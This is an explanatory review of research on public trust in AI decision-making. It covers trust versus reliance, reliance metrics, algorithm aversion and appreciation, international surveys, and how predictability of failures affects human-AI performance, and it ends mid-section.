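# Public trust in AI decision-making: predictability, mistakes, human-like qualities and human oversight

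## What it means to trust a machine

Researchers on trust in AI decision-making study when people let a machine judge or decide for them, and whether they are wise to do so. They include psychologists, engineers, computer scientists and philosophers. The field grew out of older work on autopilots, factory controllers and other automation, which found that people sometimes followed machines they should have checked and sometimes ignored machines that would have helped them.

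Suppose a doctor tells a patient that software read the chest scan and found nothing suspicious. The patient cannot check the reading, and will bear the harm if the software missed a tumour. Whether the patient should go home or ask for a radiologist to look as well depends partly on the patient's attitude to the software, partly on what the hospital offers, and partly on how good the software is. In everyday talk, people use the word "trust" without distinguishing these three things.

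### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The engineers Lee and See (2004) gave one of the most cited definitions of trust in *Trust in automation*. They defined it as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. *Not so different after all*, a paper by Rousseau, Sitkin and colleagues (1998) about trust within and between firms, puts trust a step closer to action. It defines trust as a psychological state that includes "the intention to accept vulnerability" based on positive expectations about another's intentions or behaviour. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) adopted this definition for an experiment on AI errors, *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*.

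Lee and See fit both attitude and intention into a sequence that they took from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, so the gap between the two matters less than it seems. Beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. The patient believes that the software catches most tumours, feels comfortable leaving the matter to it (an attitude), decides against a second reading (an intention) and goes home without one (a behaviour). Together, the two definitions make trust a willingness to be vulnerable to a person or machine because one expects it to do well. Reliance is the behaviour at the end of the sequence, which means following the machine's advice or letting it act.

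People can rely on a machine without trusting it, or trust it without relying on it. A patient who doubts the software but lives four hours from the nearest radiologist may go home anyway, relying on it despite the doubt. Lee and See note that operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it may still lack the time to switch it on, or may find that doing so takes more effort than it saves.

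Trustworthiness, unlike trust and reliance, is a property of the machine. It is how far the machine deserves trust on a given task, so software that is excellent on lung tumours may be poor on hairline fractures. Patients can distrust a trustworthy program or trust a bad one.

Researchers call trust calibrated when it rises and falls with how well the machine performs. Lee and See collected examples of over-reliance, which means following a machine when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which means rejecting it when it is right. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

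People can also trust a machine the right amount for a bad reason. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical user who trusts a program because its interface looks polished. The program may deserve that trust, since a company that can afford good designers may well be able to afford good engineers too. But the user would still trust it if someone quietly made its predictions worse. The paper calls such trust unwarranted. Researchers can test for it by measuring people's trust, changing how well the machine actually performs, and measuring trust again. Only the part of the trust that changes with the machine's performance is warranted.

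Both definitions also require that the person has something to lose. Someone with nothing at stake may be confident in a machine, but by these definitions they are not trusting it. This makes trust hard to study in a laboratory. Jacovi and colleagues looked at seven sets of language tasks commonly used to study explanations of AI output, and judged that only two or three were both laborious and consequential enough for a question about trust to be meaningful. Freel and colleagues addressed the problem by asking 364 online participants to imagine themselves as military operators or social-media moderators. This raised the imagined stakes but not the participants' own, since they were paid a flat rate of $12 an hour.

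### Questionnaires, choices and advice

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) compared twelve questionnaires, which range from 3 items to 40. Some items are about trust itself ("I trust the system"). Others are about what the machine can do ("The system performs the task accurately"), whether the user understands it, or the company behind it ("The developers are trustworthy"). Only half of the questionnaires cover morality, such as whether the system acts in the user's interest, as well as performance. If a hospital gave the same patients two of these questionnaires, the scores could differ just because the questions covered different things.

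A second approach is to watch what people choose. Researchers give participants a task and let them hand it to a human or a machine. These choices are one source of evidence for algorithm aversion, a preference for a human over an algorithm that does as well or better. They show how people behave, but factors other than trust can influence them. In an experiment from 2000 that Lee and See describe, Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues had participants run a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant and let them delegate control of a pump. Some could delegate to an automatic controller, and others to what they believed was a second operator but was actually the same controller. Trust was more closely related to the decision when participants thought they were delegating to a machine. When they thought they were delegating to a person, those who believed they seemed untrustworthy to others were more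 likely to give up control.

For numerical judgements there is a finer measure, the weight of advice. A person makes a first estimate, sees the advice and then gives a final estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor measures a growth on a scan at 10 millimetres, the software gives 18, and the doctor settles on 12. The weight of advice is (12 − 10) / (18 − 10) = 2/8, or 0.25, so the doctor moved a quarter of the way towards the software's figure. A score of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and a score of 1 means the doctor adopted it. If the advice equals the doctor's first estimate, the denominator is zero and there is no score.

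The weight of advice measures how much influence a machine has, not whether it should have that much, because the formula doesn't include the correct answer. If the growth really measures 10 millimetres, the doctor should not have changed the estimate at all, and if it measures 18, the doctor changed it much too little. The weight of advice is 0.25 in both cases.

People's stated attitudes often don't match their behaviour when researchers measure both. In research from 2002 that Lee and See cite, people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but left the automated aids unused more often. Everett and colleagues describe a recent cross-cultural study of moral advice in which participants said they trusted AI advisers less than human ones but revised their judgements about as much in response to either.

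### A hundred decisions

To find out whether reliance is appropriate, a researcher has to know when the machine was right. Suppose software gives a yes-or-no reading of 100 scans and gets 80 right. A doctor sees each reading and decides whether to follow it.

| | Doctor follows | Doctor rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Software wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

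Under-reliance is the share of the software's correct readings that the doctor rejected, which was 8 of 80, or 10 percent. Over-reliance is the share of its wrong readings that the doctor followed, which was 12 of 20, or 60 percent. Because each rate has its own denominator, a doctor can seem sensible most of the time and still accept more than half of the software's errors.

The doctor's final decisions are right 80 times (72 + 8), the same as the software alone. A colleague who accepted every reading without checking it would also be right 80 times, with 100 percent over-reliance and no under-reliance, so we can't distinguish the two doctors by accuracy alone.

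Suppose a third doctor knows that the software is right 80 percent of the time and so follows it in 80 percent of cases, chosen at random. Of 100 cases, the doctor will on average follow 64 of the 80 right readings and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. That makes 68 correct decisions, compared with 80 for the software alone. Matching trust to a system's overall accuracy, which sounds like calibrated trust, is not much use unless trust also varies with the case. Lee and See use the term "specificity" for part of this, meaning how closely a person's trust follows the performance of a particular function at a particular moment, rather than the system's general record.

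These calculations look only at the doctor's final decision. In April 2026 Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and found three rival ways of scoring them. The "traditional" view compares the advice with the final decision, as above. The "appropriateness" view also records what the person thought before seeing the advice, and drops the cases in which person and machine agreed from the start, since agreement there could be coincidence. The "dominance" view keeps every case and sorts them by whether the machine's influence helped or harmed. Half of the possible cases are enough to show how the labels diverge:

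| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

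If a doctor corrects a mistake because of the software, this is appropriate reliance under the traditional view but beneficial over-reliance under the dominance view.

The choice of formula can change a result drastically. Suppose the doctor in the earlier example, who followed 12 wrong readings, had already made the same mistake independently in 8 of those cases. The doctor then gave up a right answer for the software's wrong one only 4 times. In the main text of Raees and Papangelis, any acceptance of wrong advice counts as over-reliance, which gives 60 percent. The formula in their appendix counts only changes from right to wrong and divides them by all the cases in which person and machine disagreed at first. With 28 such disagreements, over-reliance is 4/28, or about 14 percent. (The appendix also prints the formula for weight of advice with its numerator and denominator swapped.) Even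 a careful review of measurement can contain two definitions of its central quantity, so readers should look up the formula before they compare percentages from different experiments.

The 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed also differed in what they reported. Ten took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Sixteen reported accuracy, thirteen over-reliance and only eight under-reliance, so there is more evidence on people who follow machines too readily than on people who dismiss them. Only one used the weight of advice. Twenty relied on novices, mostly crowd workers, and seven used simulated AI. These studies are still more rigorous than much of the field, because the review excluded those that had measured only attitudes or simple agreement with the machine. Researchers in the wider field use terms even more loosely. Everett and colleagues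 point out that when people change their minds after an AI's recommendation, some researchers record this as trusting behaviour and others as persuasion.

### Whether people can trust machines or only rely on them

Some philosophers think the phrase "trust in AI" is confused, because people rely on machines but do not trust them. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, traces this objection to decades of philosophical work on trust, much of which goes back to Annette Baier's 1986 essay "Trust and Antitrust". Baier gives the example of Immanuel Kant, whose walks were so regular that his neighbours could set their clocks by him. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they had only relied on his habits.

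Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Trust is open to betrayal. Mere reliance is open only to disappointment.
2. Betrayal needs a will. The one who betrays must be capable of good will towards the other person, or of honouring a commitment, and must fall short.
3. Machines have no will. They bear nobody good or ill will, and they cannot commit themselves to anything.
4. So a machine cannot betray anyone, and people can rely on it but never trust it.

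If the software misses the tumour, then, the patient is badly harmed, but the software has not wronged the patient, any more than a collapsing chair wrongs the person sitting on it. The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to keep the phrase "trust in AI" has to reject a premise or place the trust in something other than the software.

Some look to a machine's makers for the will that trust requires. Lee and See grant that automation "lacks intentionality", but add that it embodies the intentions of the people who design it for a purpose. Designers, hospitals and regulators all have wills. A company that knew its software missed small tumours and sold it regardless would have betrayed the patient in Baier's full sense. This explains well where betrayal can happen, but it implies that the patient trusts the company and merely relies on the program. A patient may also trust the company without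 being willing to rely on the program, if they think the makers are entirely honest but the product isn't ready.

Jacovi and colleagues instead define trust in an AI as believing that it will keep to a contract, a stated or unstated agreement about what it does, and accepting vulnerability on that basis. The contract might be "finds tumours larger than five millimetres" or "works equally well for men and women", and a patient can trust the software on either one without the other. This definition makes trust specific enough to test, and they like the word "contract" because it implies an obligation on the developer.

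It is weaker as an answer to Baier. A program that fails to meet its specification has not broken a promise, because whoever published the specification made the promise, not the program. The paper also restricts "AI" to automation to which the user attributes intent, and allows that trust in any other machine can count as reliance. The difference between trusting and relying then depends on how the user sees the machine, not on whether it has a will. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) also note, in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, that a person can believe in a contract regardless of how trustworthy the system actually is.

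The remaining reply appeals to how people talk. In a 2026 study that Everett and colleagues cite, participants accepted "I trust the AI" as a normal thing to say and rejected the same sentence about the moon or the number five. But the moon and the number five do nothing on anyone's behalf, so the contrast may show only that people keep the word for things that perform some service. A climber's rope would be a harder comparison, because many people would say they trust one, though nobody thinks ropes have intentions. People could also be wrong to talk this way, as they were for centuries when they said the sun went round the earth.

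Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, approaches the dispute by asking what the concept of trust is for. On this approach, a useful concept should distinguish trust from reliance, help explain what people do, fit how they feel when things go wrong, and make sense of distrust. The psychologists' definition does fairly well at explaining behaviour and distrust. It accounts less well for feelings, because expecting a machine to do well can explain disappointment when it fails but not a sense of betrayal, which people may feel towards machines that seem human, whether or not the feeling is justified.

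Baier's argument is a strong objection to the idea that software can owe a patient loyalty. It is a much weaker objection to the experiments, because the attitude they measure does not require the machine to have a will. A patient who expects the software to be right, and is therefore willing to go home without a second reading, is in a definite state of mind. That state is distinct from the act of going home, and it may or may not match the software's record of accuracy. Someone who reserves "trust" for relations between people will need another name for that state, and will still want to know what causes it.

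## Which decisions the public will hand to machines

Between November 2024 and January 2025, the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*). Sixty-six percent said they intentionally used AI regularly, but 46 percent were willing to trust it, for example by relying on its output or giving it the information it needs to work. Both examples involve making oneself vulnerable, so the survey measured something close to trust as psychologists define it.

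In all 47 countries, people had more confidence in AI's technical ability than in its safety, security or effects on society. A patient might think software reads scans accurately and still worry about who else will see them.

### How trust differs between countries and years

In emerging economies, 57 percent of people trusted AI and 80 percent reported using it, compared with 39 percent and 58 percent in advanced economies. Gillespie and her co-authors suggest that AI offers people in emerging economies a bigger improvement on what they already have.

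Part of the gap may come from who answered the survey. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data on AI, notes that the Melbourne survey ran online and that its Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general. The differences between countries remain after controlling for age and education, but those controls can't make up for missing people who are rarely online. Other data in the same report show AI adoption rising with national income, the opposite of the survey's pattern. The gap in attitudes is better supported than the gap in use, because the polling company Ipsos also finds more excitement and less nervousness about AI in much of Asia than in Europe and North America.

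Trust in governments varies in a similar way. In the 2025 Ipsos poll, 81 percent of people in Singapore and 76 percent in Indonesia trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31 percent in the United States. People who expect the authorities to deal with a harmful system have less to fear from using one, which could explain some of the difference in trust in AI.

Ipsos has put many of the same statements to people each year since 2022. The 2025 poll covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries. Stanford HAI gives these percentages agreeing:

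| Statement | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products and services "have more benefits than drawbacks" | 52 | 54 | 55 | 59 |
| They "make me nervous" | 39 | 52 | 50 | 52 |
| They "make me excited" | – | 54 | 53 | 53 |
| I trust companies that use AI to "protect my personal data" | – | 50 | 47 | 48 |
| I trust AI "to not discriminate or show bias" | – | 56 | 54 | 55 |

The mix of countries changes from year to year, so a shift of a point or two means little. The two large changes are a 13-point jump in nervousness between 2022 and 2023 and a 7-point rise since 2022 in the share who see more benefits than drawbacks. Both can rise together because a person can agree with both statements. Pollsters get gloomier results when they make people weigh their feelings against each other. The Pew Research Center's 25-country survey, *How People Around the World View AI*, found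 more people concerned than excited.

### Why use can rise while trust falls

The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* compares the 2025 results with an earlier study of 17 countries, conducted before ChatGPT's release in 2022. People became less trusting of AI and more worried about it as more of them used it. This is puzzling because, at any one time, groups that use AI more also tend to trust it more, including people in emerging economies, younger people and university graduates.

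Many people rely on AI in a way that would require trust if they thought about it. In the same survey, 66 percent of employees using AI had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56 percent had made mistakes in their work because of it. This doesn't fit the explanation that most use is harmless, like asking a chatbot to suggest a birthday present and ignoring the bad ideas, which hardly makes anyone vulnerable. Some employees may feel they have little choice, as half were worried about being left behind if they did not use AI.

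Newcomers could also lower the level of trust among users. Suppose 40 percent of people use AI, and 60 percent of these users trust it, compared with 30 percent of non-users. Overall trust is then 42 percent (0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 30). If use grows to 66 percent and the newcomers keep their old attitudes, trust among users falls to about 48 percent. Overall trust stays at 42 percent because nobody has changed their mind. An influx of wary users can therefore explain why trust fails to rise with use. But if trust falls across comparable populations, some people must have become less trusting.

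Respondents had reasons to trust AI less. In the 2025 survey, 43 percent had experienced or seen harms from AI, such as misinformation, inaccurate results or a loss of privacy. For many respondents, "AI" had probably also come to mean chatbots that write essays rather than film recommendations and voice assistants. Lower trust may therefore be better calibrated, or it may be a response to a different technology. The survey did not measure how well the systems performed, so it can't show which explanation is right.

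Public opinion of AI also varies widely by task, which questions about AI in general don't show. In a 2024 Pew survey of 5,410 American adults, whose results Stanford HAI republished, 44 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, but only 19 percent expected this for criminal justice and 10 percent for the news. AI experts were more hopeful about all three, at 84, 32 and 18 percent, but ranked them in the same order. Researchers have used experiments to study why people welcome machines in some decisions and not others.

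### When people prefer an algorithm's advice

Psychologists long assumed that people distrust algorithms. In a 1954 book, Paul Meehl wrote that clinicians were sceptical when researchers showed them that simple statistical formulas predicted better than they did. Similar anecdotes accumulated for decades before anyone properly tested whether people distrust algorithms.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave everyone the same advice and changed only its label. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then received an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Some read that an algorithm had calculated the estimate from earlier participants' guesses, and others read that it was the average of those guesses. Both descriptions were true, because averaging is a simple algorithm.

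The researchers then calculated the weight of advice, or how far people moved towards the estimate they were given. They ran similar experiments on where songs would place in the *Billboard* chart and on how attractive, funny and enjoyable a fictional person would find a possible date.

| Task | Participants | "Algorithm" | "People" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
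| Chart position of songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Weight again, with advice from one other participant | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

On average, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would have moved to 152 after advice from "an algorithm" and to 149 after the same advice from "people". The three-pound difference is small, but the preference appeared in every task. When Logg and colleagues let another 52 people choose an adviser for the weight task, 39 chose the algorithm over another participant. The researchers also asked 119 academics to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment. On average, the academics expected people to give human advice 14 percentage points more weight than algorithmic advice, but people gave it about 11 points less.

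Participants showed algorithm appreciation, meaning that the same advice influenced them more under the "algorithm" label than under the "people" label. But they gave it too little weight in both cases. When advice comes from one randomly chosen person, the most accurate policy is usually to split the difference between that advice and your own estimate, a weight of 0.5. The advice here was an average of several hundred guesses, which deserves more weight than that, yet participants gave it less than 0.5 under either label.

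The human advisers in these experiments were also strangers with no special skill. In a 2006 study by Promberger and Baron, which Logg and colleagues cite, people who imagined being patients followed a recommendation to have an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. People can therefore prefer an algorithm to a stranger's guess and still trust a doctor's recommendation over an algorithm's.

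People preferred algorithms less strongly when the alternative was their own judgement. Logg and colleagues asked 403 people to estimate how American states ranked by number of airline passengers, with a bonus for accuracy. Some chose between a statistical model's estimate and another participant's, while others chose between the model's estimate and their own. The second group favoured the model less strongly. Professional forecasters in national security also gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Some apparent distrust of machines is therefore confidence in one's own judgement. Even in the 2015 experiments that made the term "algorithm aversion" famous, participants who had not seen the algorithm make mistakes chose it more often than they chose a human forecaster.

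### Subjective tasks, unique patients and moral decisions

In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, such as giving dating advice. People assumed that algorithms lacked the abilities these tasks require. When the researchers described a task so that it sounded more objective, people became more willing to leave it to an algorithm.

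Logg's attraction experiment seems to conflict with this, since whether Julia would enjoy dinner with a particular man is highly subjective. One difference is that the human alternative was 48 strangers. Few people would think strangers have any insight into Julia's tastes, but people might expect it of a friend or a counsellor.

People hesitate to leave medical diagnosis to a machine, even though diagnosis is about as objective as human judgement gets. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge argued that people think of themselves as unlike other patients and expect a machine to treat everyone the same, a worry they called "uniqueness neglect". As this explanation predicts, resistance was stronger in people who considered themselves especially unusual, and it disappeared when the care sounded tailored to the individual or when the patient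 was somebody else. It also disappeared when the machine only supported a doctor's decision.

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray reported nine studies on moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. They attributed people's objections to a belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel. People still objected when the machine's decision turned out well, so they were not just predicting bad results. They found the machine more acceptable when it only gave advice or was described as more expert, but the aversion was hard to remove completely.

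These three explanations overlap, but each implies a different approach to design. If people doubt a machine's ability, evidence of good performance should win them over. If they fear that it will overlook their circumstances, it should ask about those circumstances. If they think that only a being with a mind should make certain decisions, neither approach will help much.

### Capability and personal treatment

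In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to reconcile the conflicting findings with a meta-analysis that pooled 442 results from 163 studies, with 82,078 participants in all. Each study had compared people's responses to an AI and to a human in the same role. They proposed that people prefer the AI only when it seems more capable than a human at the task and the task does not seem to call for personal treatment, and that otherwise people prefer the human.

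MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes research covering 93 decision contexts, from fraud detection to therapy. Coders, rather than the original participants, rated how capable AI seemed in each context and how much the context called for personal treatment, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*.

Where both conditions held, people preferred AI, with an average effect of d = 0.27. Everywhere else they preferred humans, and more strongly, with d = −0.50. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. A d of 0.27 means that if we picked one person who had judged the AI and one who had judged the human, the first would be more favourable about 58 percent of the time. With a d of −0.50, that falls to about 36 percent. In both cases, many people differed from the average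 preference.

The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation* breaks the results down further, in one version by splitting the contexts at the median ratings for capability and personal treatment. It also gives an estimated range in which 80 percent of new results should fall.

| How capable AI seems | Need for personal treatment | Average d | Expected range |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.20 | −0.26 to 0.66 |
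| High | High | −0.36 | −0.88 to 0.15 |
| Low | High | −0.40 | −1.15 to 0.35 |
| Low | Low | −0.70 | −1.87 to 0.46 |

People preferred AI only in the top row, as predicted. Surprisingly, aversion was strongest in the bottom row, where AI seemed weak and nobody needed personal treatment, so the effects of the two factors do not simply add together. When eight extreme results were excluded, the four averages were 0.27, −0.43, −0.36 and −0.47. The preference for AI in the top row is therefore robust, but the order of the other three rows is less certain.

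The ranges are wide. If the true effects follow a bell curve, more than a quarter of new studies of the kind in the top row would still find a preference for humans. The rule describes averages well but is much less good at predicting how people will react to a particular product.

It is hardly surprising that people prefer whatever seems more capable. The more informative half of the rule is that capability isn't enough, but the evidence for this comes from comparing contexts that differ in many ways besides the need for personal treatment. A diagnosis, for example, is more personal than a sales forecast, but it is also more frightening and harder to reverse. The paper also tested two rival ways of sorting tasks, by how much logical reasoning and how much emotion they involve. None of the combinations tested identified the tasks where people prefer AI. This counts against a simple version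 of the objective–subjective distinction, although "involves logical reasoning" is only a rough stand-in for "objective".

Qin and colleagues found a stronger preference for AI when it was a physical robot rather than a disembodied algorithm, when each participant judged only the AI or only the human, and in countries with low unemployment. Aversion was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use, which fits the lower trust that Gillespie and colleagues found in advanced economies. Within countries, however, university graduates trust AI more than other people do. A country's level of education is therefore probably a proxy for something else, and the country-level finding doesn't show that schooling makes individuals suspicious of machines.

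The newest article in the supplement's list dates from 2022, so most participants in these studies had never used a chatbot like today's. If the rule is right, preferences should shift toward AI as it comes to seem more capable, but mainly for impersonal tasks. A second meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), covered 440 results on how consumers respond to AI, from two decades of experiments with 76,142 participants. It found a mild average aversion (d = −0.21) that has shrunk over time. On questions about competence and performance, the aversion was close to zero in the most recent years. It was also smaller in more realistic studies, so laboratory experiments may exaggerate it.

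### A stock forecast, a diagnosis and a prison sentence

The rule is easiest to apply to stock price forecasts. A share price doesn't depend on who is asking, and people find it plausible that a machine could process more data than an analyst. MIT Sloan (2025) lists stock trends among the things for which people readily turn to AI. If an investor instead asks whether to sell shares to pay for a child's education, the answer depends on the investor's debts, plans and tolerance for risk. The rule predicts that more people will then want a human adviser, even if the forecast behind the advice is the same.

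Diagnosis can meet one of the two conditions but not the other. AI can match or beat doctors at recognising skin cancer, but people resist it because they feel the task calls for personal attention. Jackson Lu, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, told MIT that people want "a human doctor who can see them as distinct from other people". That wish can be reasonable, since a patient's history can change what a mole is likely to be, and software that ignores the history needs improving. The wish is less reasonable if the software already takes the history into account and the patient assumes that it doesn't. The remedy then is a better explanation of what the software does.

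The rule predicts that people will be averse to machines deciding prison sentences, because they expect a judge to consider the particular defendant. Americans' low hopes for AI in criminal justice fit this prediction, but they fit Bigman and Gray's explanation equally well. An experiment could test the two explanations against each other by describing a system that considers every relevant circumstance and is demonstrably fairer than human judges. People who objected only to impersonal treatment would accept this system, while people who objected to a machine sentencing anyone would still reject it. Lu accepts that considerations other than capability and personal treatment matter, and punishment is likely to involve one of them.

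Two people can also see the same decision differently. In an example from MIT Sloan, a recruiter sees ranking CVs as an impersonal chore, while the applicants see it as a judgement about them. A court official with a backlog of cases and a defendant awaiting sentence might disagree in the same way. Asking "the public" about AI in hiring or sentencing mixes these views.

### Judging advice and acting on it

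Another meta-analysis, described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, separates experiments that treat participants as bystanders, who evaluate the advice, from those that treat them as decision-makers, who must accept or reject it. Bystanders showed no significant preference between AI and human output, but decision-makers generally preferred human advice. For instance, people rated health plans from an AI as highly as those from a human, but were more likely to adopt the human's. The preference for human advice was weaker when the decision felt remote, such as when it had little relevance to the participant's own life.

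This challenges the idea that the type of task alone determines whether people will let AI make a decision. A patient may think an AI's treatment plan is excellent and still not want to follow it. Similarly, Qin and colleagues found a stronger preference for AI in what people said than in what they did.

Acting on advice can't be the whole explanation either. Logg's participants acted on the advice when they revised their estimates, often with a prize at stake, and they still gave more weight to the algorithm. Guessing a stranger's weight is remote from people's own lives, which would explain a weaker preference for human advice but not a preference for the algorithm. To explain that, we also need people's belief that algorithms are good with numbers. Together, the two accounts predict the most resistance to algorithms when a decision is personal and the person must live with it, as with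 their own cancer treatment.

The difference between judging and acting also affects how to read the polls. Someone who tells Pew that AI will improve medical care is answering as a bystander, and may hesitate when the software is diagnosing them. On this evidence, we would expect people to express more support for AI than their behavior shows, but in the Melbourne survey more people used AI than were willing to trust it.

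Whether people will hand a decision to a machine probably depends partly on what else is available. In Logg's experiments, advice from a person cost no more and took no longer than advice from an algorithm, so participants could choose whichever they preferred. Outside the laboratory, a person with a worrying mole may have to choose between asking a chatbot tonight and seeing a dermatologist in six weeks.

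## Predictability and knowing when a machine will fail

A machine's reliability is how often it is right, while its predictability is how well a person can tell in advance what it will do, including when it will fail. Equally reliable machines can differ a great deal in how predictable they are, and therefore in how useful they are. For example, someone choosing between asking a chatbot about a mole tonight and seeing a dermatologist in six weeks would want to know how often the chatbot is wrong about moles, but it would be more useful to know whether it is likely to be wrong about this one.

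### Two programs that are right equally often

Suppose a clinic tries out two programs that name the skin condition in a photograph. Each is right about 90 times in 100. Program A gets every photograph of tattooed skin wrong and every other photograph right. Program B also makes ten mistakes, but nobody can find a pattern in them. The trainee doctor who works with the programs is right 80 times in 100, whether or not the patient has tattoos.

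With Program A, the trainee follows the program on the 90 photographs without tattoos, where it is always right, and takes over the other ten, getting eight right, for a total of 98 correct. With Program B, the trainee has no reason to overrule one answer rather than another. Following every answer gives 90 correct, and taking over ten photographs at random gives 89 on average (90 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.8).

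Now add a Program C, which is wrong twice as often but only on tattooed or sunburnt skin.

| Program | Mistakes per 100 | Where it fails | Trainee's best policy | Correct per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Tattooed skin | Take over tattooed skin | 98 |
| B | 10 | Anywhere | Follow every answer | 90 |
| C | 20 | Tattooed or sunburnt skin | Take over both | 96 |

The clinic does better with C than with B, but a buyer who compared only accuracy would prefer B to C and see no difference between A and B. Even a program that failed on half of all photographs would do as well as Program B if the trainee knew which half (50 + 0.8 × 50 = 90), although the trainee would have to do half the work.

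The example's assumption that the trainee never misjudges which photographs to take over is optimistic. Each failure the trainee catches adds 0.8 correct answers on average, and each needless takeover loses 0.2. If the trainee caught only seven of Program A's ten failures and needlessly took over ten other photographs, the total would be 93.6 correct answers (90 + 5.6 − 2), which is still better than following Program B.

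It matters more whether the trainee can handle the cases the program gets wrong. If the trainee also struggled with tattoos and got only one of the ten right, the total would be 91, and knowing where the program fails would hardly help.

Predictability also depends on what people have noticed. Until someone at the clinic spots the problem with tattoos, Program A is no more useful than Program B.

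### Faults in a simulated milk plant

Engineers studied how operators learn a machine's faults decades before chatbots existed. Bonnie Muir (1994) drew on a theory about trust in couples. According to the theory, people trust a partner at first because the partner acts predictably, later because the partner seems to have a dependable character, and finally out of faith that goes beyond the evidence. Muir expected operators' trust in machines to grow in the same order.

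Muir and Moray (1996) tested how trust develops using a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Operators had to get the milk hot enough without burning it, and they could control the pump themselves or leave it to an automatic controller. At first, faith best predicted how much operators trusted the plant overall, followed later by dependability and then by predictability, the reverse of the expected order. This result is plausible because new operators know what a machine is for before they have seen what it does.

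When pumps were faulty, a small error that varied unpredictably lowered operators' trust more than a large error that stayed the same. An operator can compensate for a pump that always delivers 10 percent too much by asking for less, but can't do the same when a pump delivers a little too much one minute and too little the next.

Lee and Moray (1992) followed operators' trust over time in a similar plant. After a brief fault, trust fell and then recovered. When a fault persisted, trust kept falling until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it. Trust then partly recovered while the machine was still faulty. Whether operators switched to manual control depended on their trust in the controller and their confidence in their own ability.

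These results come from small groups, and the best-known ones have not replicated well. In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt Muir and Moray's plant and repeated the experiment with twelve male students, more than the original had. Each student worked with every combination of pump and display, each of which could be accurate, constantly wrong or randomly wrong. Dependability was generally the best predictor of trust throughout, and the type of fault had relatively little effect. FORRT's public atlas of replications lists the published version of Lee's study as a failed replication in its entry *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*.

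Twelve students can't settle whether people trust predictable machines more either, and they had grown up with far more automation than operators in the 1980s. But the claim is less certain than its long history of citation suggests. At the clinic, Program A still leads to more correct diagnoses, whatever the trainee feels about it. If people don't respond to predictability, though, they may fail to take advantage of it.

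### Guessing from a handful of answers

An operator in the milk plant had hours to get to know one pump. A chatbot's users see it answer a few questions and have to guess how it will do on thousands of others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied these guesses and what happens when people act on them. They start from a simple formula:

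performance in use = sum over all questions of (share of use that goes to the question) × (1 if the model answers it correctly, 0 if not)

A better model gets more questions right, but people may also give it different questions. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user has ten questions of each of the three types. The user sees that the weaker model can only do arithmetic, gives it the ten arithmetic questions and gets ten right answers. After seeing the stronger model solve some advanced problems, the user assumes it can do all mathematics, gives it all thirty questions and gets twenty right answers and ten wrong ones.

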